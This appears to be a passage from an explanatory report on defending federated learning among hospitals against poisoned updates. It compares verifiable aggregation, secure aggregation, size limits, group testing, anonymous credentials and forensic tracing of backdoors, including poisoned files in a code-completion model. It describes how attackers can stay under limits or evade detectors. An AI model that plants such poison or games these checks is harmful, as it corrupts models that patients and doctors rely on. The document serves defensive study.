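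None of this would work for the hospitals. Konstantinidis and colleagues state that their method does not apply to federated learning, because the server must own and distribute the data. A consortium could send every hospital the same public batch as a test, but a dishonest hospital might recognize the batch and process it correctly. Repeating the work also does not protect against poisoned examples. If the company's own data contain them, all the machines will return the same poisoned update.

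### Proving an exclusion without revealing it

The server is easier to check than the hospitals, since its inputs are signed messages and its rule is public. But a witness who replays its calculation sees all ten updates. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs like CustodianFL's, which establish that a statement about hidden numbers is true and reveal nothing else about them. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, anyone can check the whole path from the submitted updates to the new model:

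1. **Commit.** Each hospital scales its update to a length of 1. It publishes a commitment to every number in the scaled update and one to the original length. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: outsiders can't read the number, and the hospital can't change it. The hospital signs the commitments together with the round number and posts them on a public board that allows no deletions. Only the server gets the contents.
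2. **Compare.** The server adds up all the scaled updates and computes the cosine between each one and the sum. It proves that these figures follow from the committed numbers.
3. **Exclude.** The server compares each cosine with a public limit. It commits to a 1 for each hospital that reaches the limit and a 0 for each that doesn't, and proves that every hidden digit is correct.
4. **Average.** It multiplies each update by its hidden digit, restores the original length, adds up the results and divides by the number of accepted hospitals. It publishes the average and proves the calculation, keeping the number of accepted hospitals secret.

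An optional version of the fourth step gives each accepted hospital a weight of 1 / (1 − cosine), so updates close to the sum count for more.

The commitments allow calculation on numbers nobody can see. A commitment to w has the form

commitment = w · G + o · H

where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve and o is a random number that hides w. If someone adds a commitment to 0.9 and a commitment to 1.1, the result is a valid commitment to 2.0. A verifier can therefore compute the commitment to the sum of all updates without help from the server.

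Square roots and divisions are awkward to prove, so the third step avoids them. If s is the sum and uᵢ is a scaled update, the cosine reaches the limit L when

s · uᵢ ≥ 0 and (s · uᵢ)² ≥ L² ‖s‖²

Suppose four hospitals send updates that already have a length of 1, and the limit is 0.5:

| Hospital | Update | Cosine with the sum | Share of the plain average | Share with optional weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
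| Ordinary | (1, 0) | 0.93 | 33% | 31% |
| Ordinary | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.97 | 33% | 64% |
| Unusual patients | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.52 | 33% | 5% |
| Attacker | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The unusual hospital barely passes. With the optional weights it keeps 5 percent of the influence, which is close to exclusion.

Before checking the proofs, the verifier collects every signed submission that reached the board by the deadline. If the server has left out or replaced one, the proof fails. The server therefore can't drop a hospital for being owned by a competitor. It must exclude every hospital that falls below the limit and no others.

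Neither the public nor the excluded hospitals learn which hospitals were excluded, or how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide this deliberately, partly because an attacker who learns that the server rejected its update can adjust the next one. An auditor can therefore check very reliably whether the operator followed its procedure, but cannot find out whom it excluded.

If a consortium wanted to notify hospitals of their verdicts, the server, which knows every verdict, could open each hospital's commitment to that hospital alone. The commitment would prevent the server from lying about the digit inside. The server could also open all the commitments to a reviewer sworn to secrecy. The published protocol includes neither step, and notifying hospitals would give any attackers among them the feedback that the design is meant to withhold.

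### What the proof assumes

The guarantee of a correct calculation depends on the following conditions:

- Nobody can break the cryptography or forge a hospital's signature.
- Each hospital can submit only one update per round.
- The board never loses or alters an entry, and everyone agrees on which submissions met the deadline.
- The server doesn't help a dishonest hospital submit a wrongly scaled update. The consortium can drop this condition if every hospital proves that its scaling is correct.

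For the separate question of whether the exclusion rule works, Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that at most half of the participants are malicious. The server sees every update in full, so hospitals that don't trust it with their updates need a different kind of protection.

### Accuracy and cost

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule against six attacks, with 10 to 40 percent of participants malicious. They used the plain average and a fixed limit. The table gives the average loss in points of accuracy, compared with plain averaging without an attack:

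| Defense | Handwritten characters | Tweets | Artificial data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable rule | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| FLAegis | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Median | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Krum | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| SafeFL | 45.3 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 21.9 |

The provable rule is a simplified version of FLAegis, and the simplification lowers its score by about one point. Its lead over the median comes entirely from the handwritten characters, since the median did better on the other two datasets.

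The rule classified every participant correctly under five of the six attacks on handwritten characters. Under the sixth, its accuracy fell from 91 percent with few attackers to 81 percent with many. All the tests included attackers, so they did not measure the false-positive rate in rounds without them. That rate could be high in the version that sets the limit at the average cosine, because at least one hospital falls below the average unless all the cosines are equal. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that always splitting participants into two groups could exclude up to half of the honest ones, and they outline a provable test for whether to split.

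Their prototype produced and checked proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger systems they estimated the time per round with a calculator for cryptographic operations:

| Participants | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
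| 1,000 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The proving times look imprecise, since with 100 participants, ten times as many parameters add little more than a third to the time, although the work should grow almost in proportion. The checking times are more regular. If they keep growing in proportion to both participants and parameters, checking one round for ten hospitals and a model with 100 million parameters would take about 14 minutes, and 1,000 rounds would take ten days. An auditor could check them all or a random selection. With 100 participants and a million parameters, adding proofs that each hospital scaled its update correctly would roughly triple the checking time.

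Storage may be the bigger obstacle. A commitment on the curve used in the prototype takes about 29 bytes in compressed form, while the parameter it hides takes four. Over 1,000 rounds, the ten hospitals would post about 29 terabytes of commitments, seven times the size of the updates.

### Why the median is expensive to prove

A server can find the median of ten numbers almost instantly, but proving in zero knowledge that it did so correctly is hard. The proof must follow the same steps whatever the hidden numbers are. An ordinary sorting program chooses its next step according to which number is larger, so an observer who saw those choices would learn about the numbers. Even a single comparison takes a lot of computation, because the prover must show that a hidden difference is not negative without revealing anything about its size.

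The cosine rule requires two such comparisons per hospital to decide which ones to exclude, so ten hospitals require 20, regardless of the model's size. Keeping the number of accepted hospitals secret adds two small checks per parameter.

The median is computed separately for every parameter. Instead of sorting the values, the server could supply the median and prove that five of the ten values lie on each side of it, but that still takes ten comparisons per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters would need a billion comparisons in every round.

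Krum requires many more comparisons than the cosine rule, which compares each update only with the sum. Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, which means 45 distances for ten hospitals and 499,500 for a thousand, and then searches for each update's nearest neighbors.

The median loses part of its appeal to an auditor when the updates have to stay hidden, because a simple detector with a public limit is then much easier to check than the median.

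### Signed logs and shared ledgers

A consortium that finds that such proofs take too much computation can still record who sent what. *RollupFL* compares two ways to do this. In the first, the server keeps a log with a fingerprint of every update. In the second, each participant signs its update, and the fingerprint and signature go into a blockchain, a ledger that several parties maintain so that none of them can rewrite it alone. Both designs link each round's record to the previous round and to the resulting model, and work with plain averaging, the median or Krum.

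With 30 percent of participants malicious, the results were:

| | Server's log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers identified | 65% | 95% |
| Tampering detected | 58% | 92% |
| Time per round | 50 milliseconds | 135 milliseconds |

A round without any record took about 45 milliseconds.

These figures are hard to interpret. A signature proves that a participant sent an update, and a poisoned update with a valid signature passes every check. Someone still has to judge the update to identify its sender as an attacker, and both designs provide the same update to judge. *RollupFL* doesn't explain why a signature should raise the share of identified attackers by 30 points. It also defines tamper detection as the share of malicious updates found during verification, which mixes poisoned updates with altered records. It doesn't report how many honest participants the auditor accused.

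The test was also small, with 50 participants, 20 rounds and a simple dataset of handwritten digits, and the same participants were malicious throughout. The experiments by Lesaignoux and colleagues were of similar size, with 20 to 50 participants and at most 30 rounds. They show that the mechanisms run, but provide little evidence about how they would work in a consortium that trains for months while members join, leave and replace their signing keys.

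Ten hospitals that know one another may not need a blockchain. In PeerReview, exchanging signed fingerprints is enough to reveal a rewritten log, and each takes only 156 bytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues likewise accept an ordinary broadcast among participants in place of their public board if the participants know each other and do the auditing themselves. A shared ledger is more useful when outsiders must be able to check the record later without relying on any member to have kept it.

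After each round, the server could also use the ledger to record its verdicts, the figures behind them and a fingerprint of the new model. Every hospital could then check that the model it downloads matches the fingerprint, and a quarantined hospital would have the figures it needs to appeal.

But all the other members would also see the quarantine, and nobody could delete the entry if it was a mistake. The consortium could only add a later entry clearing the hospital. This is another reason to avoid the word "malicious", and perhaps to record only a fingerprint of the decision and give the details to the hospital and a reviewer.

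Fingerprints let the operator keep the ledger small and delete old updates, but they can only be used to check that a copy of an update is genuine, so someone must have kept a copy. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for at least some months, which would be too short to investigate a backdoor that doctors notice a year after release.

### A correct calculation by a poor rule

The protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues would fail on the ten hospitals of the running example. All ten updates point the same way, so every hospital passes, including the two attackers who sent 9. The server restores the original lengths, averages all ten numbers and publishes 2.8, with a valid proof. The cosine is far more informative for real updates, which have many dimensions. But exclusion still does not depend on length, so an attacker who finds an acceptable direction can send a very large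 update.

An attacker can also cause the rule to exclude an honest hospital. In the example with four hospitals, the server compares each update with a sum that includes the attacker's update, which lowers the unusual hospital's cosine from 0.80 to 0.52. If the limit were 0.6, the rule would exclude both the attacker and the unusual hospital. The proof would be valid here too, and the hospital would never find out.

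## When privacy protection hides individual updates

In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the public sees only commitments, but the server still reads every update. Participants may object, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Its model commonly has a parameter for each word that changes only if the owner typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the owner recently typed. *DisAgg* (2026) notes that even a server that follows every rule can learn about participants' data by studying the updates it receives.

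To compute an average, though, the server needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation gives it the sum and hides everything else.

### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to send the updates 1.0, 3.0 and 9.0. The method needs whole numbers in a fixed range, so they multiply the updates by ten and count modulo 1,000, returning to 0 after 999. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number: 417 for A and B, 850 for A and C, and 236 for B and C. In each pair, the first hospital adds the number to its scaled update and the second subtracts it.

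| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | + 417 + 850 | 277 |
| B | 30 | − 417 + 236 | 849 |
| C | 90 | − 850 − 236 | 4 |

The three numbers sent add up to 1,130, which is 130 modulo 1,000, or 13.0 after dividing by ten. This is the correct sum because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The server cannot infer anything about the 90 from hospital C's 4, since other masks could have turned any update into a 4.

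If C loses its connection before sending, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 126 from A and B instead of 40. Each hospital therefore splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and gives the pieces to the others. If enough hospitals send the server their pieces of C's secrets, it can rebuild C's two masks and remove them.

This repair creates a new risk if C was only slow. Its 4 then arrives when the server already knows both masks, so the server can recover the 90 from 4 + 850 + 236. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant add a second, private mask. The server may request the pieces of either C's shared masks or its private mask, and honest participants never hand over both.

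With 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as unprotected updates would need. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding masks as a major obstacle to adding more participants.

A dishonest server could also invent nine of ten participants and subtract their numbers from the sum to get the real participant's number. The fuller version of the protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) prevents this by having participants register identities that the others can verify.

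### What the server can no longer do

With secure aggregation, the ten hospitals' server receives only the sum of their updates, 28. It can compute the plain average, 2.8, but a single poisoner can move that average to any value. The server can't sort the updates to find a median, measure the distances between them that Krum needs, or compare their directions as FLTrust does.

Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all participants follow the rules and only the server misbehaves, so their 2016 protocol was not designed to stop poisoners. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any parameters it likes once encryption hides them. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (September 2026) still called it unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation.

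A few robust aggregation rules can work when the server sees only sums of updates. Software can approximate the geometric median by repeatedly taking weighted averages, with each participant's weight based on how far its update is from the previous estimate. Participants can calculate these weights themselves, so the server needs only the sums. But this roughly triples the communication, and a dishonest participant can claim any weight. Centered clipping also relies on participants' honesty if they shorten their own updates.

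*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* makes Krum and other distance-based rules possible by splitting the work between two servers that must not collude. The servers learn how similar the participants' updates are. The paper describes this leak as marginal for large models, but two hospitals with similar updates may well treat similar patients.

### A size limit on hidden updates

Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023), in *PINE*, also use two servers that must not collude, but reveal less. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking shares, one for each server. Hospital B could split its 30 into 712 and 318, which add up to 30 modulo 1,000. Each server adds up the shares it holds, and the two totals together give the sum of all updates. Before adding a participant's shares, the servers check that

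(first number)² + (second number)² + … ≤ B

where B is a public limit. They learn whether the update passes, and nothing else about it.

An oversized number can pass the check because the count starts again at 0 when it reaches 1,000. If the limit on the square is 100, an honest participant can send at most 10. But an attacker who sends 32 also appears to pass, because the square, 1,024, is counted as 24. Earlier methods prevented this by having participants submit every number bit by bit, which increased communication by more than 1,500 percent.

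PINE instead multiplies each number in the update by −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and adds the results. The total is very probably small if the update is short, and likely to be large if the squares have wrapped around. The participant repeats this several times and only has to prove that a few totals are small. For a million parameters, this adds 0.49 percent to communication, at settings where an oversized update has about a one in a quadrillion chance of passing.

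With a limit of 3.5 on the length of an update, the servers would reject both 9s, and the remaining updates would average 1.25. But the attackers know the limit and can raise the average to 1.70 by sending 3.5 each, or lower it to 0.30 by sending −3.5 each. A limit of 1.5 would keep the average between 0.55 and 1.15, but the hospital with unusual patients would have to shorten its 3.0 to 1.5. Rothblum and colleagues cite evidence that size limits work against many realistic attacks, but acknowledge that no method can completely prevent model poisoning.

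A rejection under PINE is better evidence than a detector's flag. Every hospital knows the limit in advance and can scale down its update to fit, so unusual patients never force it to exceed the limit. If the servers ran the protocol correctly, a rejected hospital almost certainly had a software fault or ignored the limit. PINE reveals nothing to the servers about a poisoner who stays within the limit.

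### Testing hospitals in groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) looks for malicious participants using a method related to pooled medical testing, in which laboratories save tests by combining samples from several patients and testing individuals only if the pool is positive. The server puts participants into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group, so it sees one sum per group. It tests each sum and uses the pattern of results to infer which participants are probably malicious.

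Their smallest example has five participants and two groups. Group 1 contains participants 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains 2, 3 and 5. If only group 1 fails its test, participant 2 must be innocent, because group 2 passed. If both fail, participant 2 may have spoiled both, or each group may have its own attacker. Assuming that the tests are never wrong and that each participant has a 20 percent chance of being malicious, the probabilities are:

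| Groups that fail | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 | Participant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group 1 | 56% | 0 | 0 | 56% | 0 |
| Both | 32% | 66% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

FedGT does the same calculation for larger groups and allows for tests that are wrong 5 percent of the time. One version flags every participant whose odds of being an attacker exceed a limit. The other estimates how many attackers there are and flags that many participants, starting with the most suspect.

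The server tests each group's combined model on 100 trusted examples and clusters the groups by performance. It treats the best cluster as clean and all others as contaminated, so it clears at least one group even if every group contains an attacker. When attackers relabeled one class as another, the test misclassified 5 percent of groups on handwritten digits, 9 percent on CIFAR-10 and almost 20 percent on images of skin lesions.

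The main experiments had 15 participants in eight groups of four. In a simulation with a 5 percent test error, the version with a limit on the odds misjudged nobody when there was one attacker. By the paper's definitions, it misjudged about two of the 15 participants when there were three attackers, and four or five when there were five attackers, counting both false positives and false negatives.

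With five attackers who relabeled one class as another, the results in percent were:

| Defense | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, skin lesions | Accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 78.1 | 38.7 | 60.3 |
| Geometric median | 25.2 | 79.7 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| FedGT, limit on the odds | 5.3 | 76.5 | 17.7 | 54.9 |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
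| Perfect removal of attackers | 3.7 | 80.5 | 20.0 | 61.0 |

The skin lesion data matter most for hospitals, because Xhemrishi and colleagues divided the images by the equipment that took them. The attackers labeled melanomas as harmless moles. FedGT with a limit on the odds reduced this error more than removing exactly the five attackers did, because it also excluded honest participants whose unusual data biased the model. But it excluded so many participants that overall accuracy fell below what it was with no defense.

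Grouping participants weakens privacy because the server sees sums of four updates instead of 15. Overlapping groups could reveal even more. If one group held A, B and C and another held only A and B, the server could subtract the second sum from the first to get C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose the groups so that no combination of sums isolates fewer than four participants. Even so, three participants can expose the fourth's update by sharing their own with the server, whereas under full secure aggregation among 15, 14 participants would have to share theirs to expose the last one.

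FedGT ran its tests in a single round, which limits the loss of privacy but misses any attacker who sends a harmless update in that round. The operator can publish the groups in advance, and an auditor with the test results can repeat the calculation. But a flagged hospital can't show that its update was harmless without revealing it. In the small example, when both groups fail, participant 2 is the main suspect only because it belongs to both.

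### A fingerprint in place of the update

In *LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026), each participant provides a short fingerprint of how its model behaves. For each class, the participant starts with ten random inputs and adjusts each one until its model responds as strongly as possible with that class. It then records the model's responses for all classes and averages them over the ten inputs. For a task with ten classes, the fingerprint has 100 numbers and takes up 400 bytes, whatever the size of the model.

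The server runs Krum, Multi-Krum or a related rule called Bulyan on the fingerprints instead of the updates. In the 11 settings where an attack worked against plain averaging, all three versions kept its success rate below 20 percent. With the full updates, Krum and Multi-Krum did about as well, but Bulyan let one backdoor succeed 53 percent of the time. All participants in these tests had similar data, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle updates from a hospital with unusual patients.

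Small fingerprints would make record-keeping much easier. For a model with 100 million parameters, ten hospitals would produce 4 terabytes of updates over 1,000 rounds but only 4 megabytes of fingerprints, and an auditor could repeat every selection from the fingerprints alone.

But LiBRA doesn't hide the updates. Participants still upload them in full because the server needs them for the combined model. An operator could add secure aggregation after the selection, but only where the rule averages the selected updates. With ten participants and two attackers, LiBRA's version of Multi-Krum selects three updates, so the server would see only their sum. Krum selects just one, so secure aggregation would still reveal that update.

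Nothing proves that a client computed its fingerprint from the update it sends. The self-reported losses that Bhaskar and colleagues use have the same weakness. An attacker can send an honest model's fingerprint with a poisoned update, and if secure aggregation hides the update, nobody can compare the two. An attacker can also look for harmful changes that barely alter the fingerprint. In the largest model tested, more than four million independent directions of change barely alter it. Tijani and colleagues leave both attacks to future work.

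### Anonymous until the faults add up

PINE hides what a hospital sent, but the servers still know which hospital sent it. Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026), in *VeilFL*, hide that as well, and reveal it in two stages if a participant keeps breaking the rules:

1. **Enroll.** An issuer checks the hospital's identity and gives it an anonymous credential based on a secret number u that only the hospital knows. The issuer files the hospital's name under a code computed from u.
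2. **Submit.** The hospital sends one share of its update to each of two servers. It proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one, and attaches a pseudonym that changes every round and an encrypted label that never changes.
3. **Check.** Two different submissions with the same pseudonym must come from the same credential, so the servers exclude both. They apply PINE's size limit to the rest and add up those that pass.
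4. **Link.** If the servers find a duplicate or an oversized update, they sign a record of the fault and enter it in a public log. A committee then decrypts the label, so the log can count faults by the same unknown participant.
5. **Identify.** Once the log holds a set number of faults under one label, a second committee can convert the label into the issuer's code, and the issuer looks up the name.

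The separation between the last two steps rests on a short piece of algebra. The label is gᵘ, where g is public. The issuer's code is Kᵘ, where K = g^κ and the second committee holds the secret κ. The committee raises the label to the power κ and gets

(gᵘ)^κ = (g^κ)ᵘ = Kᵘ

Nobody knows a practical way to derive the code from the label without κ. No committee member holds a whole key, so several must cooperate to use one. The two committees share no members.

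The measured costs are small:

| Operation | Median cost |
|---|---|
| Create a submission | 2.11 milliseconds |
| Check a submission | 3.01 milliseconds |
| Check a submission in a batch of 1,000 | 1.86 milliseconds |
| Link a fault, with five of nine committee members | 3.97 milliseconds |
| Identify a participant, with five of nine committee members | 4.27 milliseconds |
| Extra data per submission | 1,248 bytes |

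These timings come from one laptop and leave out PINE itself, the network and the training. The updates had only 1,000 numbers, so creating a submission for a real model would take longer.

The guarantees also depend on conditions that a consortium would have to secure in other ways. Mishra and colleagues assume that servers follow the rules and don't collude, that the issuer and log are honest, and that no committee has too many corrupt members. They don't protect against fake registrations, shared credentials, or network addresses that reveal who sent an update.

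The most important exclusion is harmful updates that stay within the size limit. If the limit is 3.5 and two attackers send 3.5 in every round, they raise the average from 1.25 to 1.70 each time without committing a fault. The log stays empty, and the committees never have grounds to open anything. A backdoor that needs only small changes to the model would escape detection in the same way.

### How far staged disclosure settles the conflict

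Auditors need evidence of what each participant did, but participants want to keep it private. A limit on the size of updates largely avoids this conflict because one yes-or-no answer is enough to establish a breach and reveals almost nothing about patients. VeilFL adds a sensible procedure for naming the participant responsible. No organization can do this alone, and one accident doesn't expose anyone if the consortium requires several faults before naming a participant. A hospital can also compute its own label, find its faults in the public log, and repair its software before it has enough faults to be named.

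However, the log's evidence is stronger for some faults than for others. Anyone can verify from the public records that two submissions came from the same credential. For an oversized update, the log holds only the two servers' signatures, so an auditor who doubts the servers cannot check the finding by recalculating it. The auditor should also watch for policy changes, because replacing a committee's keys or changing the required number of faults resets every count to zero.

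Even if the count is correct, the cause may be a software fault that sends an oversized update in every round, so the second opening justifies an investigation more than an expulsion. WhiteCloak, an earlier system that Mishra and colleagues discuss, blocks repeat offenders without naming them. That may be enough to protect the model, but the consortium would not know which hospital to ask about what went wrong.

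A consortium might add a rule about direction, such as a minimum cosine with a reference update, to catch poisoners who respect the size limit. This would bring back the false positives that a size limit avoids. The hospital with unusual patients can meet the size limit by shortening its update, which still reflects its patients' data, but it could meet the direction rule only by misreporting what those data imply. If it reported accurately, its faults would accumulate under one label until the second committee revealed its name, while an attacker who imitated the majority would stay anonymous.

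Staged disclosure therefore settles who may learn a name and when, but only for breaches that the servers can recognize without seeing the update. For other harm, the consortium needs a way to reopen updates it has already accepted. The two servers could each keep their shares and combine them only if an independent reviewer orders it after harm is discovered. This would conflict with VeilFL's guarantee that nobody will open an accepted submission, and data protection law would require the operator to justify keeping the shares. Ten hospitals could allow this reopening in their contract and choose the reviewer together. Phone owners have no comparable say, so for them the stronger guarantee of anonymity is probably worth the loss of evidence.

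## Tracing the source after harm is found

An operator that can re-examine accepted updates has a third option besides removing poisoners and limiting their effect. It can use a robust rule such as the median during training, keep records of the updates, and look for a culprit only after harm is found, for example when doctors discover that the model misreads certain tumors. Investigators can then search for the updates that pushed the model toward that specific error, even if those updates seemed ordinary at the time.

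### From a wrong answer to the training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed how a company that holds all its training data can do this. The company starts with one misread input and the wrong answer the model gave:

1. **Describe.** For each training example, it calculates how the model's last layer would have to change for the model to forget the example. Forgetting means giving every possible answer the same probability.
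2. **Cluster.** Software splits the examples into two groups with similar effects on the model.
3. **Unlearn.** The company trains the model a little further, so that it forgets one group but still fits all the other examples.
4. **Test.** It gives the altered model the misread input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the attack didn't depend on that group, and the company clears it.
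5. **Repeat.** It splits the remaining examples again, until it can't clear any more. The examples left over are the suspects.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training scans carry a small mark and the false label "healthy". The software separates 600 unmarked scans from the rest. Removing their influence from the model does not stop it from labeling a marked tumor healthy, so the company clears all 600. It later clears the other 300 unmarked scans in the same way. Removing the influence of the last 100 would correct the error, so they remain under suspicion.

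The method tests groups of examples because a backdoor usually needs many poisoned examples, and each one has little effect by itself. When Shan and colleagues tried a standard technique that estimates the influence of single examples, its precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were both below 69 percent on CIFAR-10. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, their own method had precision of at least 98.4 percent and recall of at least 96.8 percent. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

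In most of the tests on images with false labels, a tenth of the training data was poisoned. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a code-completion model, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The method missed 17 to 89 percent of the poisoned files, depending on the attack.

Their alternative, CodeTracer, needs only the training files and the bad completion. A language model describes the security flaw in the completion, a search retrieves the 500 most similar files, and the model checks each one for the same flaw. CodeTracer missed at most 3 percent of the poisoned files, and each trace cost about 33 cents.

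In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, which Gao and colleagues report as a false-positive rate of 0.00. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Those files may well contain the same mistake that the attacker planted, made by honest programmers. CodeTracer shows that a file resembles the bad output, which is weaker evidence than testing how the model behaves once the file's influence is removed.

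*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) still measures influence through a language model's internal representations. It reports nearly 100 percent precision with 5 percent of the training examples poisoned.

### From a wrong answer to the participants

A federated server has no training examples to cluster, but it may have the updates. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, gives each participant a score for its influence on the error:

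influence of participant i = −Σₜ αₜ · (gₜ · uᵢₜ)

The sum covers the rounds the server saved. In round t, uᵢₜ is the participant's update, αₜ is the step size the server used to apply the updates, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the wrong answer. A positive influence means the participant's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

An honest hospital can have a high influence too. If the wrong answer is "healthy", a screening center with mostly healthy patients will push the model toward that answer for almost any image. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score using a control image, which can be random noise, with the same label. With invented numbers, the scores could look like this:

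| Hospital | Influence on the misread tumor | Influence on the control image | Ratio of control to tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.2 | −0.1 | |
| Children's hospital | −0.1 | 0.0 | |
| Screening center | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| Attacker | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

FLForensics groups participants with similar scores and rules out groups whose average influence on the tumor isn't positive. This clears the children's hospital, however unusual its updates are. Of the remaining groups, it flags as malicious those whose ratio is no higher than the combined ratio for all the remaining groups, here 1.0 / 1.8 = 0.56. The screening center's ratio is higher, so it is cleared too.

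The researchers ran FLForensics and the training-time detector FLDetector against three targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious participants among 100, the error rates were:

| Attack | FLDetector: honest accused | FLDetector: malicious missed | FLForensics: honest accused | FLForensics: malicious missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trained on local data | 54% | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor with disguised updates | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
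| Unusual images with false labels | 80% | 100% | 0 | 10% |

Across five datasets, FLForensics flagged at most 3.8 percent of honest participants and missed at most 12.5 percent of malicious ones. The comparison with FLDetector gives FLForensics an advantage because only FLForensics uses a known bad output as its starting point.

The results also support combining tolerance with tracing. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor trained on local data worked 93 percent of the time when the server used a median, compared with 68 percent under plain averaging. Although the median did not prevent the attack, FLForensics then classified every participant correctly from the stored updates.

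Its formula treats each update as if the server had applied it alone, so under Krum a participant could score highly for updates that the server never used. To conclude that a hospital caused the error, and not just that its updates pointed toward the error, an investigator also needs the log of the weights.

### Tracing when the data stay hidden

FLForensics can't work under full secure aggregation, because the server has no individual updates to save. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different private setup, in which data owners split their data into secret shares and several servers train the model without seeing the data.

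During training, the servers store compressed gradients for every example. When someone reports an error, the servers compare the direction of the error's gradient with that of each example's gradient. They score each owner by averaging the results for its most suspicious examples (32 in the image tests), because an average over its whole dataset would hide a small amount of poison.

With ten owners and a limit meant to accuse about 0.1 percent of honest ones, UTrace found these shares of the malicious owners on CIFAR-10:

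| Attack | One malicious owner | Poison spread over four owners |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Altered images with correct labels, one target | 50.0% | 0% |
| Altered images with correct labels, backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Spreading the poison helps the attacker. But in the third row, the owner with the highest score was malicious in every test, even when no score reached the limit. Investigators could use the ranking to decide where to look first, although it wouldn't justify an accusation.

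All the owners had similar data, so these results provide little evidence about a hospital with unusual patients.

### Why a confirmed error strengthens an accusation

Investigators cannot tell from an anomaly score alone whether anyone did anything wrong. Once they have confirmed a backdoor, they know that poison came from somewhere, and this changes the odds that a given source is responsible even before they score it.

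Suppose a method catches 90 percent of malicious participants and accuses 4 percent of honest ones. When attackers are rare, most of those it accuses are honest. But if investigators know that exactly one of ten hospitals planted a backdoor, the starting odds that a given hospital did it are 1 to 9. An accusation multiplies those odds by 22.5 (90/4), which makes the probability that the accused hospital is guilty 71 percent. With the invented costs used earlier for sanctions, that justifies quarantine but not expulsion.

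Tracing works only if an attack caused the error. FLForensics labels at least one participant an attacker whenever any group has a positive influence, because at least one group's ratio is always at or below the overall ratio. In one test, where the attackers' trigger was so small that the backdoor almost never worked, FLForensics flagged ten of the 80 honest participants and none of the 20 attackers.

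The researchers adapted the method to check first whether an error comes from an attack. It correctly identified 96 percent of attack inputs and 98 percent of ordinary errors. If doctors report 1,000 ordinary errors for every ten caused by a backdoor, about two thirds of the resulting investigations would be of ordinary errors. A more direct check is to add the suspected trigger to many other scans and see whether the diagnoses change.

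### What the operator has to keep

Each method needs records that the operator must decide to keep before it knows whether there will be an attack:

| Method | Traces an error to | Records needed besides the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Training examples | The training data, the model and the training program |
| CodeTracer | Training examples | The training data |
| FLForensics | Participants | Shared models and individual updates from saved rounds |
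| UTrace | Data owners | Models from saved rounds and compressed gradients for every example |

The methods that find training examples also need a log of where each example came from, or they can't identify a supplier.

FLForensics normally saves every tenth round. For a small image model with 100 participants, 150 saved rounds took up 15 gigabytes. If ten hospitals trained a model with 100 million parameters for 1,000 rounds, saving every tenth round would take about 440 gigabytes, including the shared models, compared with more than 4 terabytes for saving every round. But with only ten saved rounds, FLForensics misidentified three of 80 honest participants as attackers, an error it did not make with 50 saved rounds.

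UTrace needs little storage but a lot of computation. Preparing the records for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours with servers that follow the rules and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that break them. With that protection, a single trace took under four minutes on a fast local network and about six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

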